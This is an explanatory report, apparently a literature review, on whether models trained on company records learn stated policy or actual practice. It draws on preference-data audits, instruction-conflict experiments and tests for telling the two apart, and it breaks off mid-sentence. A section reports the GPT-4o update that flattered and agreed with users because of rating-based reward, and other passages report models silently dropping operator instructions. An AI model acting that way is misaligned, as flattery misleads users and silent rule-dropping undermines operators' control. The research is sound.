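Choices between answers are harder to interpret because the answers usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that small classes mattered and alphabetical order didn't, but a standard preference model treats both as plausible reasons. In experiments on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 people each, letting participants correct the model's guesses about their reasons improved its predictions of their other choices.

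Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find out what an existing set of choices rewards. They convert each pair of answers into numbers that represent their meaning and take the difference. A small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks that difference down into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

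P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z measures how much more of the feature answer A has, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability. If β is positive, people tended to choose answers with more of the feature, after accounting for length. This correlation doesn't prove that the feature caused their choices. Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing.

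Some of the preferences conflicted with the aims of the people who collected or used the data. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset meant to make assistants helpful and harmless, were 14 percentage points less likely to choose answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. They may have wanted direct answers where possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to sound certain when it shouldn't.

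In another dataset, Community Alignment, annotators were 34 points less likely to choose answers that emphasized environmental sustainability. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically center or left, so hostility to the subject seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A model trained on these choices might avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

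The most serious conflict was in data from LMArena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. Answers that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win, often against answers with unsafe content. When the researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these comparisons, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its other scores did not get significantly worse. But the researchers had to use a standard from outside the votes to decide that the voters were wrong.

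A company could apply the same method to its employees' choices. If approvers consistently prefer expense decisions written in bullet points, a model trained on their feedback may learn more about formatting than about which claims to pay.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this. OpenAI thinks that users' ratings helped move the model away from this stated policy.

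OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's training added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum,

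R = w × (primary score) + (1 − w) × (user rating).

A candid answer has a primary score of 1.0 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 1.0. The candid answer scores higher when w = 0.8 (0.90 to 0.76), but the flattering answer scores higher when w = 0.5 (0.85 to 0.75). Lowering w can therefore make training favor flattery even if the policy and the users' opinions stay the same.

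User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. In a small trial, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who knew the Model Spec well, thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is OpenAI's early assessment of several combined changes, and the company published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. The case does show how a model can do well on users' ratings while departing from its developer's policy.

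### Would employees' ratings do the same?

What a model learns from employees probably depends on whether they have something to gain from the answer. An employee who asks an assistant how much vacation she has left is in much the same position as a ChatGPT user, and may give a correct but disappointing answer a thumbs-down. An approver judging someone else's expense claim doesn't get the money, but she may still want to be kind to a colleague.

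*How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, from the expense-management software company Ramp, describes this kind of leniency in finance teams, which often approve reasonable expenses that don't fully comply with policy. Ramp's AI agent might have become too lenient if the company had always treated those approvals as correct, so Ramp's staff reviewed sets of cases and decided the correct answers themselves. Ramp gives no figures for the leniency, and the example covers approvals rather than ratings of answers. Ramp's software also lets reviewers rate each of the agent's decisions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Comparing those ratings with the same reviewers' approvals would show whether they endorse their own approval decisions.

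The most detailed workplace evidence comes from Airbnb, where 40 customer-support workers judged a model's suggested replies while handling more than 5,000 real cases (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-in-the-Loop*). For each case, the workers chose between two replies, recorded whether they would use one and why, and checked the documents the model had relied on. They could also point out missing policies or unwritten best practices.

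In one comparison, the researchers trained the model only on choices where workers had called one reply "better" or "significantly better". Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures how closely its sources matched those a human cited, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers used only preferred replies that workers had also adopted, the citation score rose to 0.137 instead, and helpfulness rose less, to 0.718.

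This resembles the GPT-4o case on a small scale, but it isn't evidence that the workers' feedback pulled the model away from Airbnb's policies. In the main experiment, the model's score for factual accuracy and policy compliance rose from 0.851 to 0.882 after training on the feedback. But support workers judged compliance, so a misreading of policy they all shared could have gone unnoticed.

### Approval and practice

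Airbnb also had human and AI reviewers check whether workers' recorded judgments matched the replies those workers sent to customers. For choices between replies, the agreement score was 0.832 when workers gave feedback as part of their job and 0.635 under the company's earlier system of labeling old logs and simulated cases in spreadsheets. The two systems differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working on a live case. Waiting until after the conversation to give feedback made little difference to these scores.

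Even on live cases, workers' stated preferences sometimes conflicted with the replies they sent. Airbnb treated these conflicts as errors and used an AI filter to help remove them. Some probably were errors, but in others, the worker may have approved of one reply and had a practical reason to send another. A company trying to learn its actual practice would want to keep those cases and ask about them.

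Edits and overrides are usually better evidence of practice than ratings, because they take effect in the employee's work. An employee who overrides a model to pay a claim is deciding to pay it. But, as with recorded work, people may act differently if they know they are training a model. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) tested this in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People who believed their decisions would train an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when this cost them money.

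Although the payouts were only $1 to $6 and a game between strangers is very different from an expense department, the choices had real costs, and they changed because people thought a model would learn from them. Feedback can therefore capture what people want a model to do, which may differ from both the rule and their own habits. An approver who has paid small claims without receipts for years might reject the next one because she doesn't want the model to learn to approve them. She might even stop approving them herself. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, participants kept making the fairer choices after learning that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

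## Which signals carry both policy and practice?

Many company records carry both policy and practice, because people write procedures after seeing what works and fill in forms with the rules in mind. The usual sorting, which treats written text as policy and records of conduct as practice, therefore misclassifies much of what a company might give a model.

### Written text that carries practice

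A manager may post the receipt rule in a team chat, and an approver may later write in the same chat that she has just paid a $60 claim without a receipt. Both messages are text, but only the manager's states the policy. A model that searches the chat could find either one.

Some procedures are existing practice written down. If a support manager reads last year's tickets and writes a guide to how the team solved common problems, the result looks like policy. Zha and colleagues similarly used software to turn recordings of SF Express auditors into written rules. Such a guide becomes stated policy if the company adopts it, but a model receives the same text either way.

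Instructions for a model can also come to reflect actual practice when people amend them after mistakes. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for making such amendments at the Canadian bank BMO, where an AI agent audits the paystubs, tax slips and other financial documents that people submit with mortgage applications. The agent follows "skills", which are written procedures included in its input.

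A language model first split the bank's 78 policy documents into sections and rewrote each section as a skill. It was instructed not to add rules that weren't in the source text, so the skills began as stated policy. ESCROW then revises them using test cases, each containing a description of a problem, a task, and a way to score the result. New cases come from reviewers' notes and overrides, traces of the agent's steps, and policy amendments.

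Several copies of a language model study different batches of cases and propose edits to the skills. ESCROW rewrites the skills using the edits that enough copies agree on, then tests the new version on the current cases and a sample of previously solved ones. It rejects the new version if the pass rate for any type of case falls more than 5% below its starting level.

The original paystub skill required the agent to check that base pay equals the hourly rate times the hours worked. The revised skill requires it to skip that check for people on a weekly or monthly salary, and to try different combinations of earnings lines before reporting that gross pay doesn't add up. An experienced auditor would probably do both without instructions.

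Shu and colleagues tested the agent on 210 cases that ESCROW had not used for its revisions. The agent passed a case if it succeeded at least once in three attempts, a looser standard than a real audit's.

| Version of the agent | Routine cases | Cases involving invented values | Cases the policy doesn't explicitly cover | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies in the prompt | 59% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
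| Skills written from the policies | 66% | 4% | 0% | 23% |
| The same skills, edited by experts | 71% | 66% | 43% | 60% |
| Skills revised by ESCROW | 86% | 91% | 63% | 80% |

The scores near zero may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases, which they sorted partly by what an agent had got wrong. Two other automatic methods that used the same feedback reached 66% and 71% overall, so most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback rather than from how ESCROW uses it.

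The paystub revisions add know-how compatible with the policy, but the same process could write a policy violation into the skill. If expense approvers kept overriding a model's rejections of $60 claims without receipts, each override could become a test case with "approve" as the right answer. The next version of the skill might then say that claims up to $75 don't need a receipt. A test case drafted from the receipt rule could prevent this, because its right answer would be "reject". A compliance officer could also prevent it, since ESCROW shows every change as a readable comparison of the old and new text.

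Once a habit is in the skills, ESCROW's retesting would help keep it there. In a replay of four 15-day periods of feedback, the pass rate on earlier cases fell from 86% to 70% when the system kept no solved cases to retest, but stayed near 84% when it kept them. Retesting is useful when the earlier answers were right, but a company that decided to enforce its receipt rule would have to find and remove the old cases that contradict it.

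### Records of conduct that carry policy

If expense software blocks payment of any claim above $50 without a receipt, every decision in its files will follow that rule. A model trained on those files would learn the stated policy from past decisions, because the approvers couldn't depart from it. BMO's agent uses tools like this for some checks. One tests whether the employment insurance deductions on a paystub exceed the legal ceiling, and the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

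Strict enforcement can hide departures from policy as well as prevent them. If employees respond by splitting a $60 taxi fare into two claims of $30, the files look compliant, and a model trained on them might learn that employees take many short taxi rides.

Synthetic examples also look like past decisions, although nobody made the decisions. Some of ESCROW's first test cases were synthetic. A language model searched for policy clauses that no skill covered and drafted a case for each, with instructions to describe only the behavior the clause called for. A company could generate 1,000 expense claims from its rulebook in the same way. Every $60 claim without a receipt would be labeled "reject", so the labels would not reflect the approvers' leniency. The mix of claims might be unrealistic, since a rulebook doesn't record what people spend money on.

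### Why a file may not describe what happened

People also complete files for readers who may question them later. The classic account is a 1967 essay by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel with Egon Bittner, available in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000). Garfinkel wanted to use a psychiatric clinic's files to study how it selected patients for treatment, but the files often lacked the information he needed. After a first attempt, the researchers decided that the coders needed a sociology degree and allowed them to draw inferences.

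Garfinkel argued that the clinic's staff had good reasons for keeping files that were bad for research. They wrote each file so that it could defend the clinic if someone later asked whether a patient had been treated properly. The file did not have to describe everything that happened, because readers who knew the clinic could fill in the rest. A model lacks that knowledge, so it would have to fill the gaps from whatever it had learned elsewhere.

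Nurses' records have a similar gap. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes administrative documents from clinical ones. Most of the administrative documents go into the patient's medical record. Most of the clinical ones do not, although nurses find them more useful in their work. A hospital that trained a model only on medical records would leave out much of what its nurses rely on.

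Suppose an approver can't close an expense claim without ticking a box on the form to confirm that they examined the supporting documents. All 1,000 claims in the file will have the tick, however many documents anyone opened, and a model trained to complete the form will learn to tick the box. The payment recorded in the same row is much better evidence of practice, because the money left the company's account.

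Garfinkel studied files that people wrote by hand or dictated. Software now records many things automatically, such as when someone opened a document, and these records are harder to adjust for an auditor's benefit. Timestamps might show that someone approved a document without opening it.

### Logs of approved exceptions

A log of approved exceptions can record policy and practice together. A useful entry includes the rule, how the decision departed from it, the reason, and who had the authority to allow it. For instance, an entry might record that the company paid a $60 taxi fare without the required receipt because the driver had no printer, and that the finance director approved it.

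In a variation on the expense example, the policy lets the director waive the receipt rule, and the director waived it for 30 of the 90 small claims that approvers paid. Only those 30 payments complied with the policy. A model given only the amount and the missing receipt can't distinguish them from the other 60.

Adding the director's decision to the training data doesn't solve this by itself. Approvers paid 60 of the 70 claims that had no waiver, so a model would still estimate an 86% chance of approval for such claims. But the company can use the log to identify the 60 unauthorized payments, then correct their labels if it wants the model to follow the policy, or keep them if it wants the model to follow the practice.

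Training on the log alone would cause a different problem. If the log lists only the exceptions the director granted, every example ends in approval, and the model never trains on a refused request. The log needs to include refusals too.

The stated reasons may also be poor evidence. A model could apply "the driver had no printer" to another taxi fare, but it could learn little from "business need" entered in 30 reason fields by someone in a hurry. The person giving the reason usually wants permission or expects a review, so the reason is closer to an espoused theory than to a record of why they made the decision. ESCROW's change history has some of the same advantages as an exception log, but it records changes to the agent's instructions, not departures from a rule in individual cases. There seems to be no published comparison of models trained on exception logs with models trained on the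 decisions alone.

### Writing for machine readers

Staff are under growing pressure to communicate in a form that AI can use, according to The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). The column, published in November by Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times, also appeared in Arabic as *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* (O'Connor, 2026).

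One of O'Connor's examples is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The report also describes work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

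Agents that can't see recent work may rely on old documents. O'Connor describes an Anthropic employee who was named in a few-months-old document about Claude merchandise. Agents kept sending this person requests for T-shirts and mugs, even though their job had changed. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has built an agent that works with employees only in open channels of the chat program Slack.

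A model would learn more about employees' actual practice if they moved their usual conversations into open channels. But O'Connor suspects that many will dislike working this way, and warns that private conversations may continue while the agents' information about the company becomes less accurate. She could write her own columns in the newspaper's publishing software, where editors and colleagues can see work in progress, but she always writes on her own device and pastes in the final draft, so a model trained on the publishing system would learn very little about how she writes.

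As with recorded work, the missing material is likely to be conduct that departs from the norm. Employees who feel exposed hide such conduct to avoid explaining it, according to Harvard Business Review's *The Transparency Trap* (2014). In Confluence (2026), communication advisers say they keep AI note-takers off by default because they think recording makes people less candid, though they acknowledge that research on AI transcription is at an early stage. In *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, Illingworth (2026) describes keeping workplace messages "dry to the point of dullness", despite having no evidence that anyone reads them.

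Most of this is opinion and personal experience, and none of it compares what employees wrote before and after they learned that AI would read it. The phone-factory study and the ultimatum game experiments make a change in behavior plausible, but they don't show how large it would be in an office chat.

Writing for machines could also make records more informative. An approver who used to write "ok" might start explaining why she paid a claim, so that an agent can handle the next one. The model would no longer have to guess her reason, although she might give only the reason she is comfortable putting on record. Messages written before employees knew about the agents are probably more candid, but they will gradually go out of date.

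### Two questions to ask of any signal

To tell whether a signal carries policy or practice, it is probably more useful to ask whether someone produced it by saying what should be done or by doing it, and whether that person expected anyone to inspect it. Whether the signal is text or a record of conduct is a poor guide. Saying what should be done tends to produce policy and doing it tends to produce practice, but people who expect inspection shift both toward what the inspector wants to see, which isn't always compliance with the rules. The phone factory's production board, for example, showed steady output rather than compliance with a procedure. These two questions are only a rule of thumb, because nobody has tested how well they predict what a model will learn.

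When an approver privately tells a new colleague not to bother with receipts below $75, her message is probably a candid description of the team's practice, because she didn't expect an inspection and her colleague will act on the advice. The usual sorting would treat the message as policy because it states what to do.

Employees complete an expense file before an annual audit as part of their work, but they do it expecting an inspection. The payments are still good evidence of practice, while the ticked boxes and written justifications mostly reflect the policy. A company could reasonably train a model on the payments and leave out the justifications.

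The revised skills at BMO describe what the agent should do, but some of their content comes from reviewers correcting real cases, and a compliance officer can inspect every change. They probably carry both the stated policy and whatever practice the reviewers were willing to let the officer see.

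## Which signal wins when policy and practice disagree?

Neither policy nor practice wins every time. In experiments, whether a model follows a written instruction or examples that contradict it depends on the model, the number of examples, their place in the input and whether the model reasons before it answers.

Which signal wins also depends on where the conflict lies. A written rule and the examples that break it may both be in the model's input. Or the rule may be in the input while the contrary practice is in the weights, because the company fine-tuned the model on old decisions. The examples can also conflict with each other, as the 100 small expense claims do.

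### An instruction against examples in the same input

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction, followed by a growing number of examples in which an assistant ignored it. In one test, a user asked the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then wrote one to 50 exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU", asked a new question, and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

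They tested 13 models on 13 instructions, and three of those models on three more. Five of the 13 main instructions required the same words every time. The other eight required varied answers, such as translating each question into Russian after a run of French translations, or writing code in JavaScript after a run of Python.

On average, models followed the instruction 27% of the time when the answer was fixed and 43% when it varied, but individual models differed widely. In the table, a model's switching point is the smallest number of contrary exchanges at which it followed the instruction half the time or less.

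| Model | Followed instruction, fixed answers | Switching point | Followed instruction, varied answers | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | None up to 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

Across all 13 models, the median switching point was two exchanges for fixed answers and six for varied ones.

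The three extra instructions helped explain why varied answers were more robust. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" after a series of exchanges in which the assistant always said "economics". The model has to read the question for this task but gives a one-word answer, and two of the three models complied at most 20% of the time. Models did better when they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a set topic. Variety in the answers therefore seems to matter more than attention to the question. Judging an expense claim is similar to the classification task, because the model has to read the claim but answers only "approve" or "reject".

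The content of the instruction also mattered. Models followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, compared with 18% for "I hate being helpful", and they followed "The earth is round" 33% of the time, compared with 23% for "The earth is flat". Much of this difference comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the agreeable or true instructions 87% of the time and the other two 6% of the time. With varied answers, the average effect was only four percentage points, and several models showed the opposite effect.

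Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. On the varied tasks, compliance rose from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4 70B. But reasoning could also lead a model away from the instruction. In one case, the user had asked for Russian but all the earlier answers were in French, and Hermes-4 reasoned that the user had probably meant French. In another, it reasoned that the right answer was "USA" but then wrote "EU".

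Models' predictions of their own behavior were also unreliable. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the fixed-answer instructions 14% of the time, but it followed them 93% of the time.

These tasks were artificial, and the contrary answers appeared in the conversation as the model's own, whereas a company's old expense claims would normally appear as other people's decisions. The instruction was in the user's first message, not in the system prompt. Models released since then may also resist the contrary answers better.

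In another test, the researchers told six models that they had written the earlier answers themselves and that the model should still follow the instruction. Five of the six then complied more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, which Camassa and Shiller attribute to noise, although the drop is large for that explanation. The average gain of eight points was not statistically significant.

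Contrary evidence can also work when it doesn't look like the model's own replies. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another. If told to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, the model should complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". Across 870 pairings of 30 words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%.

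The researchers then inserted one sentence that used "mouse" in its ordinary sense and didn't mention the instruction, and "mouse" became the more likely completion again. Similar sentences had little effect when there was no instruction. The experiment used one fairly small model and an odd task, but it shows that an example of normal usage can cancel an explicit definition.

### An instruction against a habit in the weights

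Fine-tuning can make a model almost unable to follow a changed rule in its prompt. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) invented policies for choosing a software tool's input values, with conditions nested up to three deep. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-32B on between 1,000 and 30,000 worked examples of one policy, with prompts that gave only the policy's code name. Then they gave the model the full text of a different policy and asked it to follow that one.

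The fine-tuned model completed at most 2% of the tasks, however many examples it had trained on. It completed none when the prompt listed only the parts of the old policy that had changed. Before fine-tuning, it completed 53% of tasks with a policy in its prompt. Fine-tuning barely changed its score on a general test of instruction following, so the training had not broadly damaged its ability to follow instructions.

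The experiment doesn't show how much contrary data it takes to cause this effect. After 1,000 examples, the model completed only 1% of tasks under the policy it had trained on, so it had learned little that it would need to unlearn. The result for 30,000 examples is more informative, because the model then completed 36% of tasks under the old policy. A task counted as a success only if every step was right, so it's unclear from the scores whether the model applied the old rules or made some other mistake. Each result also comes from a single training run.

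Liu and colleagues suspect that training on examples hard-codes solutions instead of teaching the model to apply rules. The model did somewhat better when they first trained it on paraphrases of the policy, questions about the policy and simulated scenarios. It then completed 9% to 25% of tasks when part of the policy changed, but no more than 8% when the whole policy changed.

A companion study with several of the same researchers found that fine-tuning can instead make a model better at following changed rules. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about images by working through a decision tree, then changed the tree's conditions and put the new version in the prompt. The best method trained the model on the policy text, then on worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning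 that rewarded correct answers.

| Training | Changed policy in text only | Changed policy with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 7% |
| Worked examples only | 16% | 25% |
| Policy text, examples and reinforcement learning | 59% | 85% |

The two studies probably got different results because their models had different abilities before training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was poor at following this sort of policy, so it may have learned a general skill that carried over to the new conditions. Qwen-3-32B could already do about half its tasks from the prompt, and training on a narrow set of examples may have replaced that skill with a fixed procedure. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a company that fine-tunes a capable model only on its old decisions is closer to the Qwen-3-32B case.

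The prompt used in training also affects how far a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins in their answers, each time under one of 15 system prompts, and then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the models also mentioned goblins under most other prompts. With some more distinctive training prompts, the habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

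For each training prompt, the researchers measured how much the model's internal activity differed from its activity with no system prompt. The habit spread less when this difference was greater. Across the goblin habit and three others, the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Companies often use a generic system prompt, so Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that leniency a model learns from old expense claims could carry over to other tasks. But checking whether the leniency appears under a different prompt is a weaker test than checking whether it persists when the model is told to stop.

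Larger models can be quite good at overriding habits from their general training. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong answer in multiple-choice tests, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. They counted how often a model still gave the usual answer, using only questions it had got right under normal instructions.

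On one reading test, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave the usual answer 96% of the time, while the 27-billion-parameter model gave it 4% of the time. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the largest model gave the usual answer more often than a model a third its size.

These habits came from broad training, not from thousands of examples of one company's decisions, so they may be easier to override. The models trained on the shipping charter fall in between, because a reminder in the prompt worked only when it gave the full text of the rules. A company whose model has learned the wrong habit should therefore try stating the whole rule before it pays for retraining, but it shouldn't assume this will work.

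### Examples against each other

When examples in a prompt disagree, models don't reliably follow the majority. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small models puzzles solvable only from the examples provided. In one, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for. In the other, it had to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat".

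The researchers then changed one example so that it followed a different rule. This reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic puzzle. The loss persisted even when seven of eight examples were correct. It also depended on where the odd example came in the list, although each example carried the same amount of information.

When the odd example in the arithmetic puzzle turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer usually followed the odd example's rule (81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B). In measurements of the models' internal activity, both rules were detectable in the middle layers, and the models seemed to commit to one only in the last few. When Jiao and colleagues switched off a handful of the components that seemed most responsible for these errors, accuracy improved by up to 11% in relative terms.

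Fine-tuning a model on the 100 small claims would give the ten rejections little influence on any one verdict, but in a prompt with eight claims, a single rejection might change the answer. If a search picked eight of the 100 at random, it would have a 58% chance of including at least one rejection, so most prompts would contain a conflict. The verdict on a new claim could then depend on which old claims the search found, and in what order.

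The four models each have at most eight billion parameters, and the puzzles gave them only examples to work from. A larger model that also had a written rule might be much steadier.

### Two written rules in the same input

Policy and practice can also reach a model as two conflicting instructions. The expense policy may require a receipt above $50, for instance, while a team's own guide waives receipts below $75. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied what decides such conflicts by keeping the wording of each instruction the same and changing only how it reached the model.

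The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different styles for the names in a data file. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user, a tool's output or a saved note. They tested 14 models with public weights, most of them both with and without reasoning, which gave 26 configurations and nearly 1.9 million replies. Their main percentages count only replies that followed one of the instructions.

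The first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. A team guide pasted below the official policy in one prompt would therefore tend to lose, but it might win if a search tool supplied it later.

An operator's policy in the system message didn't always win against a later instruction. It won 6% to 17% of the time on Qwen 3 models, 12% to 42% on Qwen 3.5, and 63% and 76% on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system instructions over a user's, which is a likely reason for the difference, but the model families differ in other ways too.

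In tasks that involved tool calls or file writing, the policy did worse in the system message than the same labelled text did at the start of a user message. This was true in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. It may be related to the tool descriptions, which also go in the system message. Sending the policy after the competing instruction helped on both Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, though the policy still usually lost on Qwen 3.

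An explicit order of priority worked better for some models. When the instructions were numbered and the prompt gave priority to lower numbers, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the ranking 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. At most 3% of replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict, so an employee reading the output would usually be unable to tell that the model had dropped an instruction.

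Laddha and colleagues used short, synthetic instructions and no closed commercial models, so the exact percentages may not apply to the systems most companies buy.

### The receipt rule beside claims that break it

Suppose the company states its receipt rule in the system prompt. An employee submits a $60 taxi fare without a receipt, and a search adds eight similar past claims to the input, most of which approvers had paid. None of these experiments combined a company's rule with retrieved decisions, so any prediction of the model's response involves at least one untested step.

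| Prediction | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The paid claims pull the model toward approval | Contrary answers drew models away from an instruction, especially when answers were short | Other people's decisions have the same effect as the model's own answers |
| A rejected claim among the eight may change the verdict | One odd example in eight misled small models | It still matters when the prompt also states a rule |
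| The claims gain influence by coming after the rule | Later instructions often beat an earlier policy, depending on the model | Later examples gain from their position as later instructions do |
| Fine-tuning on old claims makes the rule in the prompt less effective | A model trained on one invented policy failed to follow another | The same happens with a simple dollar limit and real decisions |

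The inferences could be wrong in either direction. A model has less reason to stay consistent with other people's decisions than with its own earlier answers. But "EU" makes no sense as an answer to a chemistry question, while a series of paid claims is evidence that the company tolerates missing receipts. A model could reasonably conclude that the written rule is out of date, much as Hermes-4 concluded that the user had meant French. Paying is also the more obliging answer, as it was for the airline agents.

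A strong model that reasons first would probably still apply a clear $50 limit to most claims. In tests with up to 50 contrary exchanges, GPT-5.2 with reasoning followed varied instructions 92% of the time. A small model that answers "approve" or "reject" immediately would be more likely to follow the old claims. If the company had also fine-tuned the model on those claims, the model would have to apply the rule despite both the examples and the habit it learned in training, and that combination is untested.

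The company could mark which of the retrieved claims were paid against the rule, or repeat the rule after the claims. Both remedies are also inferences, but the first has some support. Most models complied more often when the contrary answers were identified as someone else's, and clearly dated drafts did no harm in the earlier customer-support tests. A note such as "paid, contrary to policy" would show the model that the payment happened and that the rule was still in force.

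## How can an organization tell which of the two its model has learned?

A company can find out by testing its model on cases where the written rule and the usual practice lead to different answers. An overall accuracy score tends to hide which one the model learned, because such cases are often a small part of the work.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose two models process the 1,000 expense claims. Both handle the 900 ordinary claims as the policy requires and as approvers did. On the 100 small claims without receipts, one model follows the rule and rejects them all, while the other copies the usual practice and pays them all. Approvers paid 90 of the 100, which gives these scores:

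| Model | Matches past decisions | Matches the rule | Small claims without receipts it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 91% | 100% | 0 of 100 |
| Copies practice | 99% | 90% | 100 of 100 |

A company would prefer the model that copies practice if it scored the models against its records, and the one that follows the rule if it scored them against the rulebook. It also can't tell from a single score what a model has learned. For example, a model that copies practice but gets 80 ordinary claims wrong matches 91% of past decisions, the same as the model that follows the rule. The company can distinguish the two directly only by checking the 100 cases where the rule and practice disagree.

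The rarer these cases are, the harder it is to tell the two models apart by overall score. If the file had only ten of them and approvers had paid nine, the models would score 99.1% and 99.9% against past decisions.

### Building a set of disagreement cases

The company first has to state its rule precisely enough for a program to apply it to past cases. In the expense file, the program would flag the 90 payments that broke the rule. Someone then has to work out what those claims have in common and add the ten similar claims that approvers rejected. A test set without those ten would make approvers look more lenient than they were. The company should also keep all 100 claims out of the training data, or the model may have memorized the answers.

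If the records contain too few suitable cases, the company can write some. *MANTRA* (2026) turns written procedures into test cases that a program can check. In one, an agent has to book a four-day economy trip from Boston to Toronto with a daily budget of $245, and must not book it twice. Such tests cover only the stated policy, so the company still needs its records or people who know the work to find out where practice differs.

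The set also needs some cases where policy and practice agree. A model that pays every small claim without a receipt may have learned the approvers' $75 tolerance, or it may pay everything. A $120 claim without a receipt would distinguish the two, because the approvers would reject it, as the rule requires.

A small number of cases can give a clear result. If a model pays 20 out of 20 randomly chosen disagreement claims, the company can be 95% confident that it would pay at least 86% of such claims. A model that would pay a smaller share would have less than a 5% chance of paying all 20.

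### Changing one fact at a time

The disagreement set shows what the model decides, but not which facts it responds to. To find out, a tester can change one fact and leave the rest of the case alone, as Karvonen and Marks did with the names on résumés. For example, the tester could submit the same taxi fare without a receipt at $45, $55, $70 and $80. A model that follows the rule should switch from paying to rejecting between $45 and $55, and one that copies practice should switch between $70 and $80. If the model follows the rule, changing the claimant's seniority should make no difference.

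The tester can also change the rule. In the version of the example where approvers paid only 40 of the 100 small claims, a model trained on their decisions might reject all 100 and appear to follow the policy. If the tester raises the limit in the prompt to $100 and the model still rejects a $60 claim without a receipt, it isn't applying the written policy.

### Fitting an equation to the model's decisions

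Some facts matter only in combination, so changing them one at a time can miss their effect. The tester can instead vary many facts at once across several hundred invented claims and fit an equation to the model's decisions, as psychologists did with people in policy capturing. For claims without receipts, a simple version is

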